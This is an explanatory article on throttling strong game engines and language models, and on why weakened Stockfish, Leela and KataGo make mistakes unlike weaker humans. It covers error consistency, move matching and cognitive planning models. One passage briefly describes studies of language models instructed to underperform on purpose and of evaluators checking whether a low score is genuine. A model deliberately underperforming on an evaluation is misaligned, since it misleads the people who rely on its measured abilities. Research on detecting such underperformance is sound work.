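# Why throttling a strong AI does not make it resemble a weaker human

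## Throttling, and how likeness to a weaker person is measured

Throttling means making a capable AI system perform worse on purpose. Chess websites do it so that ordinary players stand a chance against programs far stronger than any human. Researchers do it to language models, for instance to make them answer exam questions as a struggling student might. A throttled system can match a weaker person's overall results, but it may make its mistakes in different places.

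*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen, Kleinberg and Anderson, 2020) asks whether weakening a strong system brings it closer to human behaviour or takes it further away, and calls this the attenuation problem. Strong systems tend to have some quantity that an operator can turn down, such as computing time or training data, and performance falls with it. This makes it easy to bring a chess program down to the level of a club player, but the paper gives no reason to expect that the program also becomes more human. McIlroy-Young and colleagues knew of no quantitative evidence either way, only the impression, common among chess players, that weakened programs are easier to beat without seeming more like people. They also asked whether, if the simple reductions failed, some other series of systems could follow human skill from level to level.

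They picked chess because programs had definitively passed the best humans by 2005, and because people of every skill level, from complete amateurs to the world champion, play it online. Those people played more than a billion games in 2019, and the websites record each move.

### Settings that weaken a system

Developers and researchers have five main ways to throttle a system:

- Search depth, the number of half-moves a game program looks ahead (a half-move is one move by one player). In 2020 the free chess site Lichess offered eight computer opponents, all of them the chess program Stockfish with different depth limits.
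- Computing time. Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026), in *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, gave Stockfish ten milliseconds per move in some games and 3,000 positions per move in others. The second kind of limit allows the same amount of search on a slow computer as on a fast one.
- Amount of training. The program Leela Chess Zero learns by playing against itself, starting from random moves, so a copy saved early in training plays worse than a later copy.
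- Random errors. Stockfish has a strength-limit option under which it compares several candidate moves after a shallow search and adds a random bias that can favour a weaker one.
- Instructions. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, told language models to act as a student of low, average or high proficiency.

These methods can be combined, as when Flick and colleagues switched on the strength limit and also capped the search. Strength does not necessarily fall in proportion to the setting. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022), a study of a single-player puzzle, describes cutting the number of search simulations as the straightforward method, but one whose effect on strength is not linear. It proposes a rule that picks moves partly at random, with a "strength index" that controls how often it picks weaker moves.

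In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried four ways to throttle a language model with four billion parameters. They instructed it to underperform, raised its sampling temperature (which makes its choice of words more random), and added noise to its weights. They also trained a small add-on, a set of changes to the weights, on a weaker model's answers. A multiplier controls the add-on's strength. At 0 the model is unchanged, at 1 the add-on has the effect it had in training, and above 1 the effect is stronger.

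### Ratings, search and test scores

Chess players measure strength by Elo rating, a number worked out from wins, draws and losses against rated opponents. The difference between two ratings gives the score to expect, where a win counts 1 and a draw ½:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5, and a player with a 200-point lead has an expected score of about 0.76. After a game, a player's rating changes by a fixed factor times the difference between the actual and expected scores. With a factor of 32, a player rated 1500 who beats one rated 1700 gains about 24 points. Lichess uses a descendant of this system. In 2020 its average rating was 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000.

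Ratings have meaning only within the pool of players who produced them. Stockfish's strength limit takes a target such as 2000, but Flick and colleagues treat these targets as labels for weaker and stronger settings rather than as human ratings. When they played the settings against each other, the settings ranked in the expected order, but the gaps did not add up to a consistent Elo scale. Rating Stockfish at full strength is even harder. Its developers call a human-scale rating almost impossible, since a human would first have to take at least a handful of draws and wins from it. A rating also depends only on results, so two players with the same rating may lose in quite different ways.

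A traditional chess program, usually called an engine, searches through its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on down to the depth limit. It then scores the position at the end of each sequence of moves and picks the move that leaves it best off if the opponent always finds the best reply. The evaluation function scores each position without looking further ahead, traditionally in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn's value. Human experts wrote the scoring rules for the version of Stockfish used in the 2020 tests; newer versions use a neural network.

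A forced checkmate in five moves is nine half-moves deep, so a plain search to depth 8 misses it. Real engines don't search every branch to the same depth. Stockfish, for example, drops most branches early and follows a few, such as checks, beyond the nominal depth. An engine with a depth limit looks less far ahead, but it uses the same evaluation function as at full strength.

Leela is an open-source version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program, which reached superhuman play through self-play alone. Its policy network is a neural network that gives each legal move a probability before any search begins. Another part estimates the value of a position, and a search uses both to explore the tree of moves. Leela can also play without search by taking the move to which the policy network gives the highest probability.

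The usual measure for language models is accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. When every question has four options, blind guessing gives about 25%, so a model that scores well below that must somehow be avoiding the right answers.

### Score match and error match

Two players or test-takers have a score match when their average results are the same. They have an error match when they fail on the same items and in the same way. Suppose Anna and Ben take a ten-question test. Anna gets questions 1 to 6 right, and Ben gets 1 to 4, 7 and 8 right. Both score 60%, which is a perfect score match. Their right-or-wrong results agree on six questions, because both got 1 to 4 right and both got 9 and 10 wrong.

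Agreement on six out of ten sounds like a fair amount, but chance alone would produce most of it. If Anna's successes had nothing to do with Ben's, both would be right on 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the questions and both wrong on 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which makes 0.52 in all. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, a comparison of people and neural networks at recognising objects in pictures, corrected for this with a measure they named error consistency. It adapts Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between raters:

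κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) for two test-takers with accuracies p₁ and p₂. For Anna and Ben, κ = (0.60 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.17. A value of 1 means that they succeed and fail on exactly the same items, 0 that they agree as often as independent test-takers would, and a negative value that they agree less often than that. With both scores fixed at six out of ten, five outcomes are possible:

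| Both right | Both wrong | Observed agreement | Error consistency (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.40 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The correction matters more as scores rise. Two independent test-takers at 90% accuracy agree on 82% of items by chance, compared with 50% for two at 50% accuracy. κ also varies more by chance on short tests, so a κ of 0.17 on ten questions could easily be due to chance. Geirhos and colleagues used simulations to work out how far κ differs from zero when two observers are independent.

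Even a high κ does not prove that two minds or machines work alike. Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a similar strategy. Their example is Quicksort and Mergesort, sorting algorithms that take different steps but always produce the same list.

Error consistency is also an incomplete measure of error match, because it records whether an answer was wrong but not which wrong answer was given. If the answer to question 9 is A, and Anna picks B while Ben picks D, they count as agreeing. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure for multiple-choice tests that takes the chosen option into account. For each question, it multiplies the probabilities that two models give to the same option and adds up the products over all the options. It then corrects the average across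 questions for chance. Two models that are certain of different wrong options get an agreement of 0 on that question. Where no probabilities are available, as with people, the chosen option counts as 1 and the others as 0.

Gan and colleagues instead sort mistakes into kinds, such as errors of computation, method or comprehension, and check whether two models make them in the same proportions. This standard is looser, because two test-takers can make the same mix of mistakes on different questions.

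It is easy to find real systems that are equally able but make different errors. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 134 language models on eight safety benchmarks, where the "correct" response may be, for example, to refuse a harmful request. A 40-item test could tell the two models apart on at least one benchmark in all but 41 of the 8,911 possible pairs. The models in those 41 pairs still disagreed on a median of 1,052 items out of about 5,000. Some of that disagreement is noise, since a model does not repeat its own answers exactly. But in 24 of the pairs, the models were versions or sizes from the same vendor, which one would expect to agree most.

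### Move matching

Unlike a test, a chess position has no answer key, and several moves may be good. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg therefore used move matching, the share of positions in which a program picks the move the human player made. They sorted Lichess games into bands of 100 rating points, from 1100 to 1900, and took 10,000 games from each of the nine, with both players in the same band. They excluded the fastest formats, the first ten half-moves of each game, which players often know by heart, and any move made with under 30 seconds on the clock. That left roughly 500,000 positions per band.

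They require two things of a humanlike family of players. Each member should match human moves with high accuracy, and its accuracy should be highest at the skill level it is meant to imitate and decline for weaker and stronger players. A model of 1300-rated players should predict their moves better than those of players rated 1100 or 1900.

Neither the throttled Stockfish nor the throttled Leela met the second demand in the 2020 tests. The demand is needed because many positions have one obvious move, such as recapturing a piece, which weak and strong players alike will find. A program can match many of a beginner's moves in such positions without otherwise playing like one. No single program could come near 100% at every level, because players of different strength choose different moves.

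Move matching counts good moves along with bad ones, so a model can have a respectable match rate and still match mistakes poorly. To study mistakes separately, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg define a blunder as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least ten percentage points, as estimated from Stockfish's evaluations.

### Ability and difficulty

Accuracy gives an easy question the same weight as a hard one, a point that Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) make in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates a test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together, from right and wrong answers. Its two-parameter version is

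P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. When the two are equal, the chance of a right answer is 50%. Discrimination, a, is how sharply the question separates people above that level from people below it. With a = 1, a test-taker one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance and one a unit below has a 27% chance. With a = 3, the chances are 95% and 5%. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a dataset of school exercises, has such values for 2,548 problems, fitted to 1.7 million student responses. Low discrimination in that dataset often comes from guessing or ambiguous wording.

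The formula implies that as ability drops, test-takers should start failing hard questions before easy ones. Someone who fails easy questions but passes hard ones therefore has an unusual pattern of answers, even if their total score is ordinary. Person-fit statistics measure how unusual the pattern is.

However, the expected shape depends on whose answers were used to estimate the difficulties. Li and colleagues took theirs from tests on real students, including more than 300 medical students for each question from the United States medical licensing exam. They also fitted a simpler formula, which leaves out *a*, to language models' answers to the same questions. This gave them one ranking of difficulty for people and another for models. A throttled model that starts missing the questions that are hardest for other models will look like a weaker student only to the extent that the two rankings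 agree.

Resembling a weaker human is different from resembling a naturally weaker model, which scores lower because it is smaller or less trained, not because someone throttled it. Gan and colleagues use a naturally weaker model as their standard, comparing their throttled four-billion-parameter model with a 1.7-billion-parameter model from the same family. This comparison makes sense for an evaluator who wants to know whether a low score is genuine. But even a perfect match would show nothing about people unless the small model itself made human mistakes. A model that perfectly imitated a confused schoolchild might also not resemble any small model.

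Researchers hold four main views on how a strong system could resemble a weaker person, or why it does not. The first is that a weakened engine makes different mistakes from a person, whatever its rating. The second is that human mistakes come from limited time, attention and search, so a program under suitable limits should make similar ones. The third is that likeness has to be learned from records of human play, by a model trained to predict what people did rather than what works best. The fourth is that a strong language model can imitate a weaker person if told to.

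## The view that a weakened engine fails in its own way

On the first view, engines do not become strong the way people do, so weakening one does not take it back through the stages of human skill. A full-strength chess engine combines a very fast search with an accurate evaluation function. If an operator cuts the search short or adds errors after it, the program still has some abilities that no person has, but it lacks others that every club player has.

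### The 2020 tests of Stockfish and Leela

The best evidence for this view comes from McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, who limited Stockfish to each search depth from 1 to 15 half-moves. They tested all 15 versions on the nine sets of Lichess positions and measured how often each version matched the human's move in each rating band.

They also tested eight copies of Leela from different stages of its self-play training, ranging from almost random play to superhuman strength. Leela's own rating labels, such as 2700, rank the copies by strength but are not comparable with Lichess ratings.

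For a selection of these versions, the table gives the rating band that each matched best and its match rate there.

| Version | Band matched best | Match rate in that band |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 1900 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, depth 9 | 1900 | 39.8% |
| Stockfish, depth 11 | 1900 | 40.6% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela 1000 | 1100 | 26.3% |
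| Leela 1600 | 1100 | 31.4% |
| Leela 2200 | 1100 | 37.1% |
| Leela 2700 | 1400 | 40.2% |
| Leela 3200 | 1900 | 46.0% |

Across all the rating bands, the Stockfish versions matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. A random choice would match only a few per cent, since a typical position has 20 to 40 legal moves. But every version matched the 1900-rated players best, and its match rate fell steadily towards the weaker bands. The depth-15 version, for example, matched 1900-rated players five percentage points more often than 1100-rated ones. The strongest versions were also the best predictors for players of almost every level, so the best Stockfish version for predicting a fairly weak player's next move is one that would beat that player easily.

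An engine whose mistakes are unrelated to people's would produce this pattern. Suppose an engine finds the best move in 60% of positions and otherwise makes a mistake that no person would make, while 1900-rated players find the best move 60% of the time and 1100-rated players 50%. If the engine's successes are independent of theirs, it will match the stronger players in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of positions and the weaker ones in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. However weak the engine is, it matches stronger players more often, because good moves are the only moves it shares with people. An engine that made the typical mistakes of 1100-rated players would have additional matches with lower-rated players.

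CSSLab, the research group behind the tests, similarly describes the throttled versions as regular Stockfish with a lot of noise mixed in.

The researchers did not first pair each version of Stockfish with players of its own strength, but they didn't need to. The nine sets of moves included those of 1400-rated players, so if a version played like someone rated 1400, its match rate should have peaked on that set. No version had such a peak.

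CSSLab reports that the match rate fell as the depth limit went down from 15 to about 7, then rose as the limit went down further to 1. The engine gets weaker all the way down, so by this measure moderately strong Stockfish is less humanlike than either very strong or very weak Stockfish. CSSLab does not explain the dip.

Stockfish's strength differs considerably between depths 11, 13 and 15, but its match rates were almost the same. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg conclude from this that Stockfish gains and loses strength "largely orthogonally" to people. Orthogonal here means that a change in the engine's strength makes it neither more nor less like human players of a given level.

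Comparing the engines' moves with each other helps to explain how this is possible. Depth 11 and depth 15 chose the same move in 69% of positions, so searching four half-moves deeper changed the engine's choice in the other 31%. Yet the match rate with 1900-rated players rose only from 40.6% to 41.1%. Where the choice changed, the deeper search must have lost almost as many matches with the human players as it gained.

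Stockfish versions further apart in search depth agreed less often, and depths 1 and 15 chose the same move in only 45% of positions. Two neural networks that the same researchers trained on the games of 1100-rated and 1900-rated people agreed in 65%. Each network gives the most typical move for its rating band, which hides much of the variation between individuals. Still, the comparison suggests that 800 rating points change a human player's moves less than 14 extra half-moves of search change Stockfish's.

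Commentators had often called Leela's style more human than that of traditional engines, and its strongest copies did match more human moves than any version of Stockfish. Its weakest copies also matched the lowest-rated players best, as would be expected if they played like weaker humans. However, the match rates were low and changed only slightly with the players' ratings. Leela 2700 also predicted weak players better than the much weaker Leela 1000 did. It matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900, while Leela 1000 matched only 26.3% in its best rating band.

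Early in training, Leela probably makes many moves that a strong player would rule out at once. Weak players make such moves too, but mostly different ones. Leela's choices also changed as it trained, and the copies labelled 1000 and 3200 chose the same move in only 28% of positions.

These rates probably overstate how well the engines model human error, because both Leela and the networks trained on human games tended to match the human's move less often the worse that move was.

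### What a depth limit hides

A depth limit stops an engine from considering anything that would happen after a fixed number of half-moves. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, Berliner (1973) named the resulting errors the horizon effect.

A simple count of material will be badly wrong if the search stops when pieces are about to be captured. Programs therefore add a quiescence search, which follows captures until the position is quiet. A threat beyond the depth limit that isn't a capture doesn't affect the score.

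Berliner (1974), in *Chess as Problem Solving*, gives an example with a search of three half-moves. A black pawn attacks White's bishop on the left-hand edge of the board. The bishop can retreat one square diagonally, but another pawn can then advance and trap it. In modern notation, the program's choice comes about like this:

1. It tries the retreat, Bb3. Black replies c4, White makes any third move, and the quiescence search finds that Black wins the bishop.
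2. It tries e5 instead, a pawn advance that attacks a black knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight, so Black's best reply is to take the pawn.
3. White now retreats with Bb3. That is the third half-move, so the regular search stops.
4. The quiescence search looks only at captures. Black's c4 is not a capture, so the program scores the bishop as safe and the lost pawn as a fair price.

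After the pawn is gone, the program will still lose the bishop. On its next turn, it may give up a rook for a bishop to delay the loss again. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, an article first published in German in 1983, retells the example and adds that any human player can immediately see that the bishop is lost. A weak player might well have let the bishop get trapped, but would then lose only the bishop, and not a pawn and part of a rook's value as well.

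The horizon can also make a program take a small gain too early, which Berliner calls the positive horizon effect. In one of his endings, White has a pawn close to promotion. Searching three half-moves ahead, the program finds that pushing the pawn wins Black's knight in exchange, so it pushes. White is then left with the difficult task of forcing checkmate with only a bishop and a knight. Two quiet bishop moves would have forced the pawn through to queen, but that gain lay beyond the horizon.

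People have no such fixed horizon. Berliner describes a mating attack that starts with a queen sacrifice and lasts 19 half-moves, which a former world champion found while playing 20 games at once. He expected nearly all masters and many strong amateurs to solve it, because the main line has few branches and is fairly easy to follow once a player has the idea. The programs of 1974 searched about five half-moves ahead and could not find it. But the same amateurs sometimes overlook a capture on the next move, which a search of five half-moves would normally catch. A depth limit therefore removes long but simple calculations that people can often manage, and keeps the short ones in which people still make mistakes.

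This contrast needs some qualification for modern engines. Stockfish's play within the limit is very accurate but not perfect. It discards so many branches that at high depths it considers only about 1.5 moves per half-move on average, so it can miss some short checkmates that a plain search would have found at a much lower depth.

The crudest horizon errors have also become hard to reproduce. Friedel describes an ending that programs of the early 1980s could easily throw away by giving up pawn after pawn to save a doomed rook. In 2020 he tried to let readers experience this against a modern engine, but the engine won even when limited to a thousandth of a second per move.

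### How Stockfish chooses a worse move

The random errors in Stockfish come from its Skill Level setting, which runs from 0 to 20. At 20 the engine plays normally. At any lower level, Stockfish's source code makes it score at least four candidate moves, provided that the position has that many. It then gives each candidate an adjusted score and plays the move with the highest one:

adjusted score = score + (w × gap + spread × r) / 128

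The terms are as follows:

- *gap* is the best candidate's score minus this candidate's score.
- *spread* is the difference between the best and the worst candidate, with a maximum of one pawn.
- *w* is 120 − 2 × level.
- *r* is a random whole number from 0 to w − 1, drawn separately for each candidate.

The first part of the bonus closes most of the gap between a bad move's score and the best move's. At level 0, w is 120, so it closes 120/128 of the gap and leaves one sixteenth. The second part adds noise of at most 119/128 of a pawn, or about 0.93 pawns.

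Losing the queen for nothing is a loss of about nine pawns. At level 0 this counts as 9 / 16 = 0.56 pawns, which is less than the largest possible noise. The engine will therefore play a move that loses the queen if the move's random bonus is at least 0.56 pawns larger than the best move's and no other candidate scores higher.

How often that happens depends on the other candidates. If three of the four keep the queen and are equally good, the formula gives the losing move less than a 1% chance. But when the queen is under attack and only one of the four candidates saves it, the engine loses the queen about 19% of the time.

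The engine picks its move when the search reaches a depth of 1 plus the level, according to a copy of another part of the code on Hugging Face. The next table follows from the two rules. Its last column gives the largest loss a candidate move can have and still be chosen.

| Skill Level | Depth when the move is chosen | Share of the gap that counts | Largest noise (pawns) | Largest possible loss (pawns) |
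|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 14.9 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.14 | 0.85 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 3.5 |
| 15 | 16 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 2.3 |
| 19 | 20 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 1.8 |

A rook is worth about five pawns and a knight or bishop about three, so the engine can give away a rook at level 5 and a knight at level 10, even though its search has correctly calculated the loss. When a user asks for a rating instead of a level, the code converts the rating to a level, and 2000 becomes about level 4.2.

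The formula does not measure how easy a mistake is to notice. The piece attacking the queen may be a pawn next to it or a bishop in the far corner, half hidden behind other pieces. A person is much more likely to miss the bishop. For the engine, both mistakes lose nine pawns, so it is equally likely to make either one. Reducing the level makes large losses more likely, but it does not make the hidden ones more likely than the obvious ones.

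The rule is still in use. A July 2026 bug fix, recorded in NCM's *Dev Builds » 20260710-1817* (2026), corrected how the code calculates the spread in some endgames but did not otherwise change how it chooses moves. Developers have also copied the rule into engines for other games. rshogi-core, an engine for shogi (Japanese chess), includes an automated test of level 0 in which the program must choose a move scored at 50 over one scored at 300.

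Websites combine random errors with other limits. According to a post in the forum thread *How does stockfish level 2 work in lichess?*, Lichess's level 2 opponent searches to depth 5 at most, has 100 milliseconds per move and uses Skill Level −5. It runs on Fairy-Stockfish, an offshoot of Stockfish. If Fairy-Stockfish uses the same formula, w is 130 at that level, and the formula adds slightly more to a bad move's score than the gap between that move and the best one. The worst candidate would therefore have the highest adjusted score before any noise is added.

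### What developers and players report

People who build or play against weakened programs have long complained that these programs make unnatural mistakes. The complaints come from forum posts and project pages rather than measurements, and players may remember the strangest moves best. But the complaints cover engines and methods that the 2020 tests left out.

In January 2015, a chess player, dkl, used the forum thread *How to dumb down/weaken/humanize an engine algorithmically?* to ask for better ways to weaken an engine. At reduced strength, the program Fritz had once given up its queen for nothing, and another, Shredder, had left a piece where a pawn could take it. The player wrote that these were moves "that even a 1200 player would never do".

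The developer of Arasan slowed the engine down and mixed random numbers into its evaluation, but was not happy with the result. At low settings the random numbers dominated the evaluation, and the engine would move its king to the middle of the board in the opening, which even a beginner with a few lessons knows is unsafe.

The developer of Crafty had used a similar mixture and ran into the opposite problem. With a *purely* random evaluation and a normal search, the program still played at about 1700. This happens because of the Beal effect. When the final scores are random, a player with more moves to choose from has a better chance of finding a high one, so the search tends to favour positions in which its own side has many options and the opponent has few, which is a fairly good plan in chess. The developer had to slow the program down a great deal before it became weak. If the estimate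 is right, a program with no chess knowledge in its evaluation can reach the rating of a solid club player while choosing its moves for entirely different reasons.

Some developers try to filter out the most absurd moves. The engine Deuterium, set to a rating of 1200, ranks seven moves and starts from the seventh. If that move is far worse than the best one, the engine goes up the list until the loss is no more than about 1.8 pawns. This prevents it from giving away a queen, but the filter is still based on the size of a mistake, not on how easy it is to see.

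Others in the thread gave examples of what people really overlook: a piece that stands behind another, a pin (a piece that cannot move without exposing something more valuable), some knight moves, or the far side of the board while they are attacking. A later post in *How to dumb down/weaken/humanize an engine algorithmical* (dkl) lists the habits of beginners, who rarely castle, move the same piece several times in the opening, and give check whenever they can. Random noise would not produce these systematic habits.

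H. G. Muller, another engine programmer, suggested making a program overlook particular moves consistently throughout its search. It should even be able to overlook the capture of its own king, because otherwise it could never forget that a piece was pinned.

One developer, Ted Wong, doubted that players want a humanlike opponent. Wong thought they want one that loses in a reasonable way, without giving away its queen at random. Some weakened engines may therefore fail to resemble people partly because nobody designed them to.

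*Handicap mode*, by the developers of the chess engine Alexander, argues that random errors and depth limits lower an engine's strength without reproducing how a player of that level thinks. The developers are promoting a rival method, which switches off parts of the evaluation so that the engine lacks certain kinds of chess knowledge.

The most detailed account concerns Go, a game scored in points in which players surround territory with stones. KaTrain is a program for playing against and learning from KataGo, a superhuman Go engine. *Developing weak AIs in KaTrain*, a May 2020 account by the program's developer, sanderl, describes several attempts to make KataGo play like an amateur. By then, weak versions had played around 6,000 games on a public server.

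*Balance* aims to win by about two points and makes small mistakes whenever it is further ahead. Against ordinary players it usually won by much more, because it could not find bad enough moves quickly enough. One amateur tried it a few times and lost by more than 35 points each time. It sometimes played strange moves when ahead, and the amateur remarked that it must be hard to find a move that is bad enough and still feels natural.

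*ScoreLoss* plays each move with a probability proportional to e^(−strength × points lost). At a strength of 0.5, a move that loses two points is 37% as likely as the best move, and one that loses ten points is 0.7% as likely. Its play was varied and included some larger mistakes, but it remained extremely good at life and death, the fights over whether a group of stones can survive, where humans often make mistakes. It was weakest in the endgame, where losing a single point is a much more serious mistake.

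*Policy-Pick* draws some of the legal moves at random and plays the one that KataGo's policy network rates highest. One version drew five moves plus a third of the legal ones. Quite often every move drawn was bad, and the one it played looked odd.

*Policy-Weighted*, the developer's favourite, chooses at random among all moves above a minimum policy value and is more likely to pick better-rated ones. It avoided most of the crazy moves.

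The developer explains that points are a poor measure of human error. Missing a life-and-death problem in a corner is a very human mistake, while ignoring a direct threat to capture 20 stones is not, even though both may lose the same number of points.

KaTrain eventually produced weak players with reliable ranks. Its PyPI page, *Go/Baduk/Weiqi playing and teaching app with a variety of AIs*, lists a "Calibrated Rank Bot" that covers levels from 15 kyu, a modest amateur, to 3 dan, a strong one. The developer tuned it against other Go programs. sanderl reported that most of these bots stayed within about two grades of their intended ranks on the public server. The ranks matched well, but the calibration did not test whether the bots' mistakes resembled those of people at the same rank.

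### Newer engines and other games

The 2020 tests cover only chess, and mostly fast games in which each player had 3 to 10 minutes in total. With more time to think, weak players might make different mistakes. The researchers did not measure how often two people with the same rating choose the same move, so the 41% has no direct human benchmark, although the networks trained on human games passed 50%. The researchers also throttled Stockfish only by depth, so the case against the Skill Level rule rests on its formula and on testimony.

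Flick and colleagues, who worked with Stockfish versions from 2022 and 2026, also state that the errors of strength-limited Stockfish are not human errors. But they cite the 2020 paper for this claim and did not compare the engine's moves with people's, so their study does not independently confirm the result.

Since the tests, Stockfish has switched to a neural network for its evaluation function, which could change the moves a shallow search prefers. Leela already used a neural network in 2020, and its best versions matched more human moves than Stockfish did, but none of them closely fitted a particular level of skill. When throttled, a newer Stockfish might therefore match more human moves and still not play like a weak person.

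*Strength Estimation and Human-Like Strength Adjustment in Games*, a later study by Chen, Shih and Wu, compared several tree-search programs in Go as well as chess. The unthrottled search matched human moves well but could not play at different levels. A version with adjustable strength could, but it matched human moves least often of all the programs, 42.56% of the time in Go. A method that also learned from human games reached 51.33%. The chess results were consistent with this.

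*On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* describes a similar adjustable search. Before choosing, it discards every move it has explored much less than the most-explored move, so it never plays the worst moves. If Chen and colleagues used the same safeguard, it was not enough to make the weaker play humanlike.

Throttled engines do change in the same direction as weaker people in at least one respect, since both tend to play games in which the pieces are less entangled. Cerioli, Lee and Servedio (2025), in *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess*, measured this entanglement by drawing a network for each position, with a link wherever one piece attacks or defends another or controls an empty square. They took the largest eigenvalue of the network's matrix, which grows as the links become denser. Added up over the first 150 half-moves, this number rose roughly in line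 with rating in human games. It also rose with the amount of computation in engine games, which included games by Stockfish at fixed depths.

The relation does not hold for the very weakest play, since random moves produced extremely high tension. The measure is also coarse, because two players can reach the same total with entirely different moves. A throttled engine could match a beginner's level of tension without making any of a beginner's mistakes.

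## The view that human mistakes come from limited time, attention and search

Cognitive scientists who study planning argue that people make mistakes because they are saving effort. On this account, a weakened engine makes odd, unhumanlike mistakes because its operators limit the wrong things. A depth limit, for example, shortens the engine's search but does not impair its attention.

Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) review this research in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, and several of them have contributed to it. One strand, resource rationality, derives models of behaviour from the mental operations available to people and the time and effort these require. For example, a player who rarely checks the far side of the board saves effort in most games but plays worse in a few. If this is right, weaker players should have tighter limits.

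Some evidence suggests that chess players ration their effort sensibly. According to the review, people playing online think longer in positions where more computation would improve their choice, and stronger players do this more. But by the review's own account, there is still no step-by-step theory of how people plan in chess, and the best-tested models come from simpler games.

### The four-in-a-row model

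van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used an enlarged version of tic-tac-toe. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 4 by 9 squares, and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules take a minute to learn, but the game has about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions, so nobody can play it by working through every possibility.

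Their model scores a position by counting simple patterns: two adjacent pieces with room to grow into four, two separated pieces that could become part of a four, three in a row with the last square empty, and a finished four. It also gives credit for pieces near the centre. From the point of view of the player whose turn it is, the score is roughly

value = centre term + C × (weighted count of own patterns) − (weighted count of opponent's patterns) + random noise

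The factor C reflects that a pattern is worth more to the player who can use it immediately. To choose a move, the model goes through these steps:

1. It drops some of the patterns on the board at random and ignores them for the whole of this move. This stands for a lapse of attention.
2. It scores the position after each legal move and prunes, or permanently discards, any move that scores too far below the best one.
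3. It takes the sequence of moves that currently looks best for both sides and scores the possible continuations. It assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the player, and it corrects the value of the earlier moves accordingly.
4. It repeats the third step, with a fixed chance of stopping after each round, and then plays the move with the highest value.

This method is called best-first search. Suppose Black has two candidate moves, with scores of 2.3 and 1.8. The model looks further into the first and finds three replies for White, which would leave Black with 0.3, 4.8 or 5.2. White would choose the reply that leaves 0.3, so the first move's score falls to 0.3. The second move now looks better, so the model examines it next. Some branches therefore become several moves deep while others end after one, whereas a fixed-depth search follows every branch to the same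 depth.

Stockfish's Skill Level rule adds errors after the search, whereas the four-in-a-row model adds them before it, and this changes the kind of mistake that results. If the model has dropped the opponent's three in a row, the threat is missing from all its calculations, and it may carefully work out an attack while leaving the threat open. This is close to the consistent blindness that H. G. Muller proposed for chess engines.

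### How well the model predicts people

In the main experiment, 40 people played each other in pairs without a time limit. Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the model to each person separately and tested it on moves left out of the fitting. It predicted 40.8% of these moves, while a random guess on an empty board would be right about 3% of the time. The figure is close to the best match rates of throttled Stockfish, but the two are not comparable because the games differ and Stockfish was not fitted to individuals.

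The researchers compared the model with 22 alternatives, including versions with a component removed. They found that it predicted people well only if it scored patterns, used tree search and had some mechanism for oversights.

They also tested whether the model captured more than good play. Another 40 participants chose between two moves in positions the researchers had picked to be difficult. The model, fitted to the same people's games, predicted 58.6% of these choices, against 50% for guessing. That result is modest, but better than that of a comparison model that always chose an objectively correct move. So the model had captured some personal preferences that correct play does not explain.

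Thirty observers who knew the game watched short sequences, averaging about nine moves, and judged whether people or the model had played them. They were right only 55.4% of the time. The squares the model visited in its search also resembled the squares people looked at (an average correlation of 0.54 in ten participants whose eyes the researchers tracked). The eye-tracking evidence is useful because a program could match people's moves but choose them in a quite different way.

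### What changes with practice

The model has separate settings for attention, search and evaluation, so researchers can use it to examine what weaker players lack. Thirty people played against computer opponents in five sessions and gained about 90 Elo points between the first and the last. van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 46 of these points to fewer lapses of attention and 36 to deeper planning. The quality of the participants' evaluation, measured as its correlation with the true value of positions, fell slightly.

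They found the same two changes in 1,000 users of a mobile app who had each played at least 100 games. The evaluation also improved among these users, but it had started out worse than that of the people in the laboratory.

Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in patients with brain injuries. In *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, they fitted the model to ten patients with damage to a region at the front of the brain that is important for planning. These patients played worse than eight patients with damage elsewhere. According to the fitted model, they overlooked more patterns and planned less deeply, while their evaluation was not significantly worse. The groups were very small, and the difference in depth was not significant when the researchers compared the ten patients with healthy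 people alone.

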